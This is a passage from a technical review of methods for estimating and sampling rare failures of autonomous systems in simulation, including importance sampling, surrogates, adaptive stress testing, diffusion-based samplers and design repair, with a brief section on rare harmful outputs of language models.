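One average estimates the normalizing constant of the intermediate density divided by Zₖ₋₁, and the other estimates the same constant divided by Zₖ, so the constant cancels when one average is divided by the other. The estimate is accurate if the stages overlap. To increase the overlap, Sinha and colleagues train a *normalizing flow* at each stage, a neural network that computes an invertible map and brings the samples close to a standard normal distribution. Two stages that barely overlap may therefore overlap almost completely after mapping. The map leaves the normalizing constants unchanged once the calculation accounts for how it stretches space. It also makes the distribution easier to explore with Hamiltonian moves.

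In theory, the computation needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of log p. Going from one failure in a thousand to one in a million multiplies the computation by 4, whereas plain testing needs 1,000 times as much. The proof assumes a very large population and chains that have mixed well, so it does not apply when the chains miss a failure mode.

Sinha and colleagues compared four methods with equal budgets of 50,000 to 100,000 simulator runs. One of them, *multilevel splitting*, also works in stages, but it raises a hard threshold on J instead of raising β, so it doesn't use gradients. The table shows each method's typical relative error over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error.

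| Task | Failure probability | Plain testing | Multilevel splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| Car climbing a hill | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| Racing controller A | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
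| Racing controller B | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

Other researchers had formally verified that the hill-climbing car's neural controller always succeeds from any starting position in a given range if the starting speed is zero. When Sinha and colleagues added a small random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million. The failing region has a very irregular shape, and both methods without flows did worse than plain testing on this problem. The rockets have to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad despite a 100-dimensional sequence of gusts. All the staged methods worked well on them, and the flow made less difference.

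In the racing experiments, a single simulation took up to a minute, so the reference value came from only 2 million plain runs and was uncertain. The published error on the two racing rows therefore includes only the scatter between trials, so an estimator that missed the same failure mode in all ten trials would have scored well.

### Proposals that respond to the state

The proposals described so far fix one distribution for the whole sequence, so they handle disturbances that unfold over time poorly. Suppose the drone fails if a hundred small gusts add up to a large drift in either direction. Sampling the gusts from a normal proposal with a constant push to the right finds only the failures on the right. A proposal that pushes the drone further in the direction it has already drifted can produce failures on both sides, using the same rule at every step.

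*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* builds proposals of this kind for systems with many states and long runs. It trains the proposal by minimising the same KL divergence as the cross-entropy method, but from a softened failure distribution. It estimates the gradient from Markov chain samples. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer tested the method on four sequential systems and report more accurate estimates than those from plain Monte Carlo and earlier importance sampling methods.

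This divergence becomes very large if the proposal gives almost no probability to a region where failures lie, so minimising it favours proposals that cover every failure mode. However, the training estimates the divergence from samples. A failure mode that no sample has reached adds nothing to the estimate, so the proposal can still miss that mode.

### Replacing the simulator with a surrogate

If each run takes hours, even a few thousand are too many. Engineers can instead fit a *surrogate*, a fast statistical model, to the runs they have time for. The usual choice is a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result at an untested disturbance from the results at nearby tested ones and gives a standard deviation that grows with the distance from them.

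*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* fits a Gaussian process surrogate to pass-or-fail simulation results. Each round adds three simulator runs: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted failure boundary, and one from the predicted failure region. Early rounds favour disturbances that are likely under the prior. After the last round, the method computes the failure probability from the surrogate alone. It evaluates the surrogate on a 500 × 500 grid and adds up the prior probability of every point where the surrogate predicts failure.

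The main case study is a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, a prototype for landing an aircraft without a pilot. A flight simulator generates the images from two numbers, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. A failure is an image in which the network does not detect the runway. Moss and his co-authors, some of whom worked at the aviation company Xwing, report that their method gave better estimates than sampling methods and needed orders of magnitude fewer runs. They said in 2023 that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of machine learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

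A grid of 250,000 points is easy to evaluate when there are two inputs, but a grid of the same resolution is impossible with a hundred. A more basic weakness is that the final estimate is computed from the surrogate. If the surrogate wrongly marks a region as safe, that region adds nothing to the estimated probability of failure, and no simulator run corrects the error.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) adds such a correction. It also fits a Gaussian process, but uses it to build a proposal distribution, roughly the prior multiplied by the surrogate's probability of failure at each point. The method draws new runs from this proposal, with a slowly shrinking share from the prior, and uses each run both to improve the surrogate and to estimate p. The estimate is the surrogate's failure probability plus a weighted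 average of the differences between the simulator's results and the surrogate's predictions.

The five starting points missed three of the four separate failure regions in a two-dimensional test function, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. The estimates settled after 100 runs when the failure probability was 0.002 and after about 200 when it was 0.00009. About 75 runs were enough for a loaded beam with four uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 0.00035, and fewer than 100 for a shaft under bending and torsion with five inputs and a failure probability of 4.7 in a million. These are small, smooth engineering problems, not autonomous systems, and Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that both Gaussian processes and their way of building the proposal scale poorly with dimension.

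They prove that the proposal converges to the exact failure distribution, and say that the method therefore won't miss any failure region, but this holds only as the number of runs goes to infinity. In their two-dimensional experiments, at most 30% of the 500 later runs come directly from the prior. The chance that any of these runs hits an isolated failure region of probability 0.001 is at most about 14%. The search may also reach the region because the surrogate is uncertain there, as probably happened on the test function, but nothing guarantees this within 500 runs.

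### How a precise estimate can be far too low

The drone that also fails in gusts below −3.2 has a failure probability of 0.00204. Engineers who don't know about this weakness might use the same proposal as before, a normal distribution centred on 3. With 1,000 runs, they would typically report 0.00135 with a standard error of 0.00008. The 95% confidence interval would be about 0.0012 to 0.0015, well below the true value.

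The formula is still correct on average, which makes the error easy to overlook. Under this proposal, a draw below −3.2 has a chance of about one in 3.5 billion, and its weight would be more than a million. These draws account for the entire missing third of the failure probability. The true standard error for 1,000 runs is about 1.8, larger than any probability. But the engineers calculate the standard error from their own runs, which include no such draws and so don't reveal the problem. Repeating the test with new random numbers would give nearly the same answer and make them more confident in it.

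In a *defensive mixture*, the tester draws a fraction α of the runs from the learned proposal and the rest from the prior, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With half of the 1,000 runs from the prior, the weights never exceed 2. The engineers would still miss the negative side 71% of the time, because 500 draws from the prior are too few to reliably find an event with a probability of 0.0007. When they miss it, the estimate would again be close to 0.00135 and look precise.

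Because the mixture caps the weights, however, it allows a bound that takes unseen failures into account. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive one from an *empirical Bernstein inequality*, a general limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. With probability at least 1 − β over the random draws,

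p ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β) / (3(1 − α)(N − 1))

Here V is the observed variance of the weighted results. The last term depends only on the settings and the number of runs, so it remains even if every run gives the same result. For the two-sided drone with 1,000 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, a test that missed the negative side would give a bound of about 0.019, with 0.017 of that coming from the last term. The bound is valid, but it is more than nine times the true value. Plain testing would give a tighter bound with the same number of runs. Two failures in 1,000, about the expected number, would give an upper limit of 0.0063.

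Dietrich and colleagues use their bound to check sets of starting states from which a controller should keep a system safe. Engineers usually compute such a set from a simplified model, so the controller may fail from some of those states in a more realistic model. The starting state serves as the disturbance y. In a cruise control example, the simplified model assumes that the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car can brake at only 3. The failure probability is 0.00845, and their bound approached it faster than a standard bound for plain testing did.

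The gain was small for a simulated quadrotor drone with 12 state variables, which has to stay between two heights. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the new bound on its probability of failure was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 for the standard bound. The true value is near 0.0137, judging by 100 million plain runs. The surrogate had missed some of the failures, so the researchers drew only 15% of the runs from it. Even a perfect surrogate would give an average bound of about 0.0139 at these settings, so a little luck or rounding probably lowered the reported figure. The method still offers a guarantee that doesn't rely on the surrogate being right.

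### What the estimate supports in a decision to deploy

The safest use of estimated failure probabilities is to compare designs under the same assumptions. The two racing controllers in Sinha and colleagues' study had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, which gave no reason to prefer either, but one failed about 2.6 times as often. The researchers also set a target of one failed landing in 100,000 for the rockets. Both rockets missed the target, but only the bridge method with flows could establish this for the better rocket within the simulation budget. Engineers could then enlarge the landing pad or design a third rocket.

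An absolute claim, such as "this rocket fails 2.3 times in 100,000 landings", also requires the prior and the simulator to be right. If the prior is as far off as in the earlier gust example, reducing the statistical error from 10% to 1% is wasted effort. Sinha and colleagues warn that a gap between the assumed and the real environment could lead to overconfidence. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that their method can find dangerous scenarios even when the traffic model is inaccurate, but the estimated probability would still be unreliable.

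The runway study estimates how often a network misses the runway in a single image taken during the aircraft's approach. To estimate the risk of a bad landing from this, engineers would also need to know how errors in successive images are related, what the rest of the aircraft does when the network detects no runway, and how severe the failures are.

The probability of failure alone doesn't explain the failures, so Monteiro and colleagues propose also calculating how much each uncertain input, such as wind or sensor error, contributes to failure. The calculation reuses the failing runs from the original test. It helps a designer decide what to measure or control more tightly, provided the failing runs cover all of the failure modes.

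### Rare harmful outputs of language models

Researchers have applied the same ideas to language models, where the disturbance is the input text and a failure is an output the developer never wants to occur. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often small models produce a given word fragment when the inputs come from a specified distribution. It compares importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal scores on ordinary inputs and extrapolates its tail. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods beat plain sampling. Extrapolation doesn't need to find a failing input, which would help if the trigger were too obscure for any search to find.

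*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates from a test set to the much larger number of queries that a model receives in use. For each query, the researchers estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. The highest probability in a set rises predictably as the set grows, and they used this trend to forecast behaviour for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecast assumes that later queries resemble the tested ones. More recently, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* used importance sampling for models that almost never fail a benchmark. All of these methods need a prior over inputs, which is harder to justify for a chatbot than for wind. Users change what they ask, and attackers look for inputs that cause failures, so a low failure probability on ordinary queries gives little assurance against attack.

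## Simulation experiments that sample a range of failures

Several research groups have built samplers that produce varied sets of failures without estimating a probability. Ideally, such a set contains every kind of failure in its true proportion.

### Random walks over robot tasks

*RoCUS* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2020) samples situations in which a robot controller behaves in a way the engineer specifies, such as moving jerkily, passing close to obstacles or failing. It uses random-walk Metropolis-Hastings, which needs no gradients. The prior covers the tasks the robot may meet, and a normal density centred on the specified behaviour replaces the indicator.

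RoCUS avoids the problem of the cost's scale. The engineer chooses a share α of ordinary runs, and the program sets the width of the normal density so that roughly this share counts as a match. When the engineer wants extreme behaviour, the program converts each run's measurement to standard deviations from the average, maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and sets the target to 1. For the one-sided drone with α = 1%, about 15% of the samples would be failures, whether the engineer measures drift in metres or centimetres.

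In one experiment, a simulated robot crosses an arena with 15 randomly placed obstacle points, so the disturbance has 30 coordinates. Each sampling chain collected 10,000 samples and discarded the first half, which took one to three hours. One controller was a neural network trained on example paths. When Zhou and colleagues sampled its straightest routes, the robot nearly always passed the obstacles on the left. They restarted the chain many times to check that it wasn't just stuck on one side, and the pattern remained. The robot also stayed very close to obstacles, because the smoothed example paths did.

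In another experiment, a robot arm had to reach targets on either side of a T-shaped divider standing on a table. One controller often failed. When failures are common, the rarer successes can be more informative, so Zhou and colleagues sampled those instead. The sampled successes were all on the left, so they made the arm keep farther from the divider, and the controller then succeeded on both sides.

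The behaviours in these experiments were not very rare; the neural network, for example, got stuck in about 10% of its runs. The sampler also worked better for some controllers than for others. For a controller that steers by formula, the average deviation from a straight line fell from 0.256 in ordinary runs to 0.084 in the samples, but for the neural network it fell only from 0.378 to 0.301.

### Following gradients through the simulator

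Delecki and colleagues (2023) used gradients to sample whole sequences of disturbances. They ran 10 to 30 chains from different starting points with the *No-U-Turn sampler*, a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that ends each path when it starts to double back. They compared the results with plain testing and with particle Gibbs, a gradient-free MCMC method for which they used 1,000 simulated runs at a time.

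| Share of samples that fail | Gradient-based | Particle Gibbs | Plain testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pendulum | 98% | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| Car and pedestrian | 78% | 17% | 0.05% |
| Lunar lander | 16% | 0.024% | 0.003% |

Particle Gibbs found failures on the pendulum less often than plain testing did, so it was a weak baseline. The study also doesn't include a random walk on the same softened target, which would have shown how much the gradients contributed.

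Each gradient-based sample took 11 to 29 times as long as a plain run, because the sampler simulates several runs per sample. Delecki and colleagues report that the sampler still found failures 5 to 10 times faster than the alternatives. Their failure counts and running times imply a larger advantage over plain testing, roughly 30 times for the pendulum, 120 times for the car and 180 times for the lander. The published speeds for plain testing don't agree with the other columns of the same table.

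In the car simulations, both baselines found only collisions in which sensor noise misled the car. The gradient-based sampler also found collisions with pedestrians who changed course, including some who walked into the car after it had stopped. An engineer may decide that the car is not to blame for those, but has to see them to make that judgment. In the most likely lander failure, the altitude sensor first read slightly too low and then much too high, which kept the lander from increasing thrust at a critical moment.

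A varied sample can still contain failures in the wrong proportions. The pendulum can fall in either direction, and the sampled failures had an average log density of −17.4 in one direction and −28.1 in the other. Their overall average was −24.7, so if these averages are typical, about 68% of the sampled failures were in the less likely direction. Failures from plain testing follow the exact failure distribution, and their average of −18.4 suggests that the share should have been only about 10%. One would expect this excess if each chain stayed in the direction where it started. Such a sample reveals both weaknesses but gives a poor idea of which one matters more.

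### Sampling under constraints

A failure is of no use if the disturbance that causes it is impossible. For example, there may be a limit to how much the wind can change from one second to the next. A sampler that adds independent noise to every gust in a sequence would often exceed that limit.

Parashar, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Bayesian Inference for Testing of Autonomous Systems*, deal with this by combining a gradient-based sampler with two neural networks. A *neural projection operator* keeps the samples within a permitted region. A *variational autoencoder* (VAE), which learns to compress examples into a few numbers and rebuild them, lets the sampler explore disturbances with many dimensions.

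Their sampler uses *second-order Langevin* dynamics. In the standard form, the chain has a momentum r as well as a position y, and each step updates both:

r ← r + δ∇log π(y) − γδr + √(2γδ) ξ, then y ← y + δr

Here δ is the time step, γ is a friction coefficient and ξ is standard normal noise drawn anew at each step. The chain keeps moving in one direction when friction is low, as in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and soon loses its direction when friction is high, as in ordinary Langevin sampling. Momentum can carry a chain across a flat stretch or a shallow dip, but usually not across a valley as deep as the one between the drone's two weaknesses.

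Parashar and colleagues tested several controllers on simulated racing and path-following tasks with two small-scale research cars, F1-Tenth and AutoRally. They report finding up to twice as many failures as a random walk while using half as many samples, or up to four times as many failures per sample. These figures don't measure how varied the failures were.

According to the supplementary material, the VAE needs realistic training examples, though these need not include failures. Training on realistic examples makes the samples more plausible, but a VAE mostly produces disturbances that resemble its training data. If the examples contain no gusts from the left, the sampler may never find a weakness to such gusts.

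### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* (AST) uses reinforcement learning to find disturbances that make the system fail. At each time step, an agent chooses the next part of the disturbance, such as a gust or a sensor error. The simulator then advances one step and returns the probability of that choice and whether the system has failed. Over many runs, the agent learns which choices yield the most reward. AST requires no information about how the simulator or the system works internally.

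*Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) describes the usual reward. The agent receives the log probability of its choices, which favors likely disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the agent also receives a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failing.

With this reward, an agent testing the one-sided drone would settle on a gust of 1, which the drone withstands. A gust of 3 makes the drone fail but lowers the log density by 4.5 compared with calm air. A gust of 1 lowers it by only 0.5 and misses failure by 2, for a total loss of 2.5. A fixed penalty of more than 2 for every passing run would make the agent prefer the gust of 3, and Warner and colleagues include such a penalty in their reward.

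Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe the same danger that, without a distance term in the reward, the agent may learn to take only likely actions and never find a failure. They replaced the usual learning method with Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores promising situations and returns to them to explore further. Without a distance term, Go-Explore found collisions between a car and a pedestrian in scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

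*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using AST to test a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. The searches found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers reported to the system's developers. The results contributed to the case for certification.

### Why the agent settles on one pattern

AST looks for the most likely failure, so even a perfect agent would produce only one. For the drone that fails above 3 and below −3.2, a gust of 3 has a log density 0.62 higher than a gust of −3.2. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by always choosing a gust of 3, although a third of all failures come from gusts below −3.2. Even if the agent finds this second weakness during training, it learns to avoid those gusts.

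Rewarding the agent for randomness would in principle solve this. Suppose the agent must always cause a failure, and its reward is the log probability of the disturbance plus the entropy of its choices, a measure of how varied they are. Its best strategy is then to sample from the exact failure distribution. Some reinforcement-learning algorithms include entropy in the reward, but often with a different weight.

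Even with the right weight, the agent loses little by ignoring a failure mode. Maximising this reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the failure distribution to the agent's choices, averaged over those choices. An agent that samples the drone's positive side perfectly and ignores the other side has a divergence of only 0.41. The cross-entropy method averages over the true failures instead, so the same omission makes its divergence infinite. An agent that picks each gust from a single bell curve also can't easily represent two separate failure modes, and may do better by specialising in one.

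Engineers can still find some variety of failures by running separate searches from different starting situations, or by rewarding the agent for failures that differ from those it has already found. But the mix of failures then depends on how they ran the searches, so the number of failures of each kind doesn't measure how likely that kind is.

### Diffusion-based failure sampling, step by step

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) train a generative model to produce many different failures. Their method, DiFS, uses a *diffusion model*, the kind of neural network behind many image generators.

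To train a diffusion model, a program takes an example y and adds noise to it in many small steps:

y ← √(1 − β) y + √β × standard normal noise

The number β sets the amount of noise and can change from step to step. After the last step, almost nothing of the example remains. The network learns to reverse each step, so it can start from pure noise and gradually turn it into a new example. In DiFS, the examples are sequences of disturbances, and the network also receives a number that specifies how close to failure the resulting run should be.

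Like the cross-entropy method, DiFS has few or no failures to learn from at the start, so it works towards them in rounds:

1. Draw disturbances from the prior, simulate each one and record its cost J.
2. Set a threshold so that a fixed share of the runs, such as the worst half, lies above it.
3. Train the diffusion model on these first runs and their costs.
4. Ask the model for new disturbances with costs spread evenly between the threshold and J*, and simulate them.
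5. Add the new runs to the collection and raise the threshold so that the worst share of the new runs lies above it.
6. Retrain the model on the runs in the collection that exceed the threshold from the previous round.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the threshold reaches J*.

The training still works if the disturbances that the model generates in step 4 don't have the requested cost, because the simulator returns the true cost of each one. Requesting a particular cost also speeds up the search. On a two-dimensional test problem, DiFS needed an average of four rounds with this feature and eight without it.

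Unlike the cross-entropy method, DiFS doesn't reweight its samples to match the prior. It uses the prior only in the first step, then selects runs by cost alone. The two-sided drone shows how this could distort the result. If the cost is defined so that both weaknesses have J* = 3, about 55% of gusts with a cost near 1, which are common in the first round, are on the positive side, compared with 66% of failures. A model that kept the early split would find both weaknesses but get their proportions wrong. Whether this happens in practice depends on how the network generalises, which only experiments can show.

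### Density and coverage

To check whether a sampler matches the true failure distribution, researchers need a set of real failures from plain testing. They then use three measures:

- The *failure rate* is the share of generated disturbances that actually cause a failure.
- *Density* measures how typical the generated failures are. Draw a ball around each real failure that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. For each generated failure, count how many of these balls contain it, take the average and divide by k.
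- *Coverage* is the share of those balls that contain at least one generated failure.

A perfect sampler has a density of about 1, though density can be higher. Its coverage is usually slightly below 1, the maximum. Delecki and colleagues used 1,000 real failures, 1,000 generated ones and k = 5. With these numbers, a ball contains no generated failures only if the five failures nearest its centre are all real. The chance of this is about (1/2)⁵, or 3%, so a perfect sampler has a coverage of about 0.97.

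In the drone example, density and coverage can both be high even when a sample contains the wrong proportions of failures. A sampler that perfectly reproduces only the positive side has a density of about 1, because every failure it generates is realistic, but its coverage of 0.65 shows that about a third of the failures are missing. A sampler that finds both sides but puts only 10% of its failures on the negative side, instead of 34%, also has a density of about 1, and its coverage is about 0.90. A coverage of 0.90 therefore doesn't show that an engineer can use the sample to decide which weakness to fix first.

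### What DiFS achieved

Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with AST and with a cross-entropy method whose proposal combined two bell curves. On each problem, all three methods had the same number of simulator runs, either 50,000 or 100,000. The problems were the test function (2 dimensions), a pendulum (100), a car at an intersection (96), a lunar lander (400), and an automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground (1,200).

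DiFS had the best density and coverage on every problem. On the two-dimensional test function, its density was 0.998, its coverage 0.84 and its failure rate 90%. On the lander and the F-16, more than 66% of its samples were failures. Both competitors had coverage below 0.5 on the test function, the pendulum and the lander, the three problems with clearly separate failure modes. AST, like DiFS, had a high failure rate on the lander, but its failures resembled one another.

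The comparison needed 1,000 real failures from each system. For the lander, which fails about 0.56 times in a million runs, plain testing took 2 billion runs and the equivalent of 520 days of computation. DiFS could train and then generate 1,000 failures with about 100,000 runs, about 20,000 times fewer. For the F-16, it needed about 100 times fewer runs than plain testing. These figures exclude the time to train the network, which was similar to the simulation time on the larger problems.

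### Diffusion models at an intersection

DiFS starts every run from the same situation. Wang and colleagues extended it so that the model also receives the starting positions and speeds of two cars at an intersection. The disturbance is the error in one car's view of the other, given as four numbers at each of 23 time steps. The car under test always came from the south, and they trained a separate model for each direction from which the other car could arrive.

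In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the diffusion model and the second for the cross-entropy method.

| Other car comes from | Collisions per million plain runs | Failure rate | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3% / 0% | 0.90 / none | 0.80 / none |
| North | 757 | 0.5% / 1.3% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9% / 0.7% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
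| East | 92.5 | 1.6% / 1.4% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

The diffusion model was most useful where collisions were rarest. In the south scenario, the cross-entropy method found no collisions. Plain testing would need about 690 million runs to find 1,000 collisions, and the trained diffusion model needs about 4,700. In the north scenario, the model needs about 210,000 runs, only six times fewer than plain testing.

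The diffusion model did much worse in the west scenario. Its coverage was 0.43, so more than half of the real failures had no generated failure nearby, even though its density was 0.87, which alone might suggest a good match. Wang and colleagues explain that a sampler may have to accept a lower failure rate to cover more kinds of failure. That may hold for the north scenario, where the cross-entropy method had the higher failure rate and the lower coverage. But it doesn't explain the diffusion model's results, because its failure rate and coverage were both much higher in the south than in the west.

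Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) report in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* that they first tried to train one model for all four directions. Failures from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed those from the other directions, so they used separate models instead.

This outcome was partly correct, since collisions with cars from the north are about 500 times as frequent as those with cars from the south. If all four directions are equally common, a sample of 1,000 failures in their true proportions would contain only one or two from the south. An engineer who wants to see every kind of failure therefore has to give up those proportions, at least at first. Training a model for each direction is a sensible compromise, because the engineer can estimate how common each direction is and combine the samples later.

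### Judging coverage when the true distribution is unknown

Researchers can calculate density and coverage only if plain testing finds enough real failures. Wang and colleagues needed three weeks on a computer cluster to collect these failures.

The 2023 study by Delecki and colleagues uses a measure that needs no real failures. It lays a grid over the space of disturbances and finds the distance d from each grid point to the nearest sampled failure. If g is the spacing of the grid, the score is

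1 − average of min(d, g)/g

The score is 0 if no failure lies within one grid spacing of any grid point, and approaches 1 as the failures fill the space. On the pendulum, the gradient-based sampler scored 0.75 and plain testing 0.024. But the gradient-based sampler had found about 9,800 failures and plain testing only about 30, and extra failures can raise the score but never lower it. The measure also ignores the prior, so a failure that occurs only in a hurricane counts as much as a likely one. In a space with many dimensions, a full grid is impossible, so the score depends on which coarser grid the researchers choose.

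Another option is to check the sampler on an easier version of the problem, in which failures are more common. If the two-sided drone counted as failing above 2 or below −2.2, plain testing would need about 27,000 runs to collect 1,000 failures, instead of 490,000. A sampler with poor coverage on this version is unlikely to do better on the original, but one with good coverage may still do poorly there, because some weaknesses appear only under extreme conditions.

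Engineers can also estimate the chance that the next failure sampled will be of a new kind. If they sort 300 independent samples into kinds and six of the kinds appear only once, a standard statistical estimate puts that chance at about 6/300, or 2%. The estimate covers only failures that the sampler can reach. An AST agent that has settled on one pattern would produce 300 similar failures and an estimate of zero, so it helps to compare samplers that work in different ways. If a random walk or a second diffusion model finds a kind of failure that the first sampler missed, the first sample was incomplete. Even samplers that find the same kinds of failure may all miss others.

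### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ most in what they need from the simulator and in how well their samples represent real failures.

| Method | Simulator runs in the experiments | Needs gradients | Largest disturbance | Match to the failure distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk (RoCUS) | 10,000 per chain | No | 30 numbers for fixed controllers | Softened target; no comparison with real failures |
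| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | Time equivalent to 110,000–870,000 plain runs | Yes | At least 50 numbers | Varied, but proportions on the pendulum look wrong |
| Adaptive stress testing | 50,000–100,000 | No | 1,200 numbers | Tends to settle on one pattern |
| DiFS | 50,000–100,000 | No | 1,200 numbers | Best density and coverage of the three methods compared |

Constrained Langevin sampling also needs gradients, plus realistic examples of disturbances. It makes the most sense when the rules about what is possible are too complicated to write into the prior.

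For a simulator without gradients, DiFS is the best-supported choice if the engineers can run tens of thousands of simulations. If they can't, AST may find one useful failure sooner. The choice is less clear for a differentiable simulator, because the published experiments don't compare DiFS with a gradient-based sampler on the same system. The 2023 and 2024 studies both include a pendulum and a lunar lander, but they use different controllers, disturbances and definitions of failure. The gradient-based sampler's 16% failure rate on one lander therefore can't be compared directly with DiFS's rate of more than 66% on the other.

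## Simulation experiments that predict failures and repair the design

A sampler such as DiFS leaves the redesign to engineers. Dawson and Fan's algorithm also proposes the redesign, by alternating between searching for a design's failures and repairing the design. A test of the algorithm therefore has to check whether the predicted failures match those the finished design will meet, and whether that design is better than the ones simpler methods produce.

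### Five tasks and two baselines

Dawson and Fan tried the algorithm on five simulated tasks, three of them in a small and a large version.

| Task | Design x | Numbers in x | Disturbance y | Numbers in y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Paths of 6 or 12 seeker robots | 60 or 120 | Paths of 10 or 20 hiders | 100 or 200 |
| Formation flight | Paths of 5 or 10 drones | 30 or 100 | Wind field and strength of radio links | 1,280 |
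| Power grid | Settings for generators and loads | 32 or 98 | State of each transmission line | 20 or 80 |
| F-16 | Controller that keeps a diving jet off the ground | about 1,800 | Starting altitude, angles and rotation rates | 5 |
| Pushing | Network that plans a push | about 1,200 | Object's size, mass, balance and friction, plus measurement errors | 7 |

In formation flight, the drones must reach a goal without losing radio contact. The penalty is ten times the swarm's final distance from the goal, plus a term that grows as the radio network comes close to splitting and reaches 100 when it splits. The F-16 starts at about 1,500 feet with its nose pointing 36 degrees down on average. A published controller cannot recover the aircraft from every starting state in the range, so Dawson and Fan add a neural network that helps control it below a certain altitude. In the pushing task, a robot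 arm must slide an object aside without tipping it over.

They compared the algorithm with two baselines. *Domain randomisation* looks for the design with the lowest average cost over random disturbances. *Adversarial gradient descent* alternates between attack and repair, as the algorithm does, but only follows the gradient uphill for disturbances and downhill for designs, with no noise and no acceptance test. Every method used the same population sizes and number of simulator runs.

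Equal population sizes put domain randomisation at a disadvantage. In the 2024 experiments, Dawson and colleagues ran it on a fixed set of random disturbances, with populations of 5 or 10. If a condition occurs 5% of the time, ten random draws miss it in 60% of cases and five draws miss it in 77%. Engineers usually draw new disturbances throughout training when they use domain randomisation, so these comparisons probably understate what it can do.

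### What 100,000 random disturbances revealed

For each method, Dawson and Fan compared the finished design's cost on the failures that the method predicted with its cost on 100,000 random disturbances. If the predictions are good, the highest cost among them should be at least as high as the highest cost among the random disturbances.

On the formation and grid tasks, both baselines failed this check. Their designs handled every predicted failure, so an engineer would have declared the repair complete, but the random tests showed a long tail of failures. On the search task, adversarial gradient descent predicted useful failures and domain randomisation did not, probably because a hider on a random path often wanders into view, while adversarial gradient descent searches for paths that stay out of view.

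Dawson and Fan's algorithm predicted the worst-case cost accurately on these tasks both with and without gradients. This suggests that sampling mattered more than gradients for accurate prediction. The evidence is slightly unclear, because Dawson and Fan write that the gradient-free version finished with quenching, which needs gradients. That may be a mistake, since elsewhere they describe quenching as an option for gradient-based sampling.

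In formation flight, the algorithm's designs were much better than those of either baseline. In the search task, they were slightly better than those of adversarial gradient descent but no better than those of domain randomisation.

The costs also don't always match the stated definition of failure. A search fails if any hider escapes, but the cost is the sum, over all hiders, of the closest distance to a seeker minus the sensing range. Suppose the range is 0.25 metres and the closest distance is 5 centimetres for each of four hiders, while a fifth stays half a metre out of range. The cost is 4 × (−0.2) + 0.5 = −0.3. This is below Dawson and colleagues' threshold of −0.1 for this task, so the run passes even though one hider escaped.

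### The power grid in detail

According to MIT News, Dawson and Fan decided to work on power grids because of a 2021 winter storm in Texas that left more than 4.5 million homes and businesses without power. In their version of the problem, an operator must choose settings in advance that will still work if transmission lines fail.

The design x contains the power output and voltage of each generator and the power that each load draws, all within fixed limits. The operator can therefore raise generation or cut some customers' supply, or do both. The disturbance y has one number per line. The simulator uses an S-shaped function to convert each number into the fraction of the line's normal admittance (how easily it carries current) that remains. At y = 0, half remains. The simulator then solves the alternating-current power flow equations and returns the voltages and power flows across the network.

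The cost is

J = cost of generation + 100 × (total amount by which the network exceeds its limits)

The limits apply to voltages, generator capacities and customers' requirements.

The prior gives each line's y its own bell curve, centred so that y falls below zero 5% of the time. Dawson and Fan treat this 5% as the chance that a line fails, but a line whose y is just below zero has lost only about half its admittance. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, a line loses more than nine-tenths of its admittance only about once in 16,000 draws, so most of the failures counted in the 5% are weakened lines rather than dead ones.

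By the 5% definition, though, failures are common. The larger network has 80 lines, so an average of four fail in each random draw, and at least one fails in 98% of draws. Any given pair fails together in about 250 of the 100,000 test draws. Random testing would therefore have produced the kind of two-line failure MIT News described. At the speed Dawson and colleagues measured in 2024, 100,000 runs of the larger network would take about 18 minutes. The algorithm's settings for this task imply about 200,000 runs.

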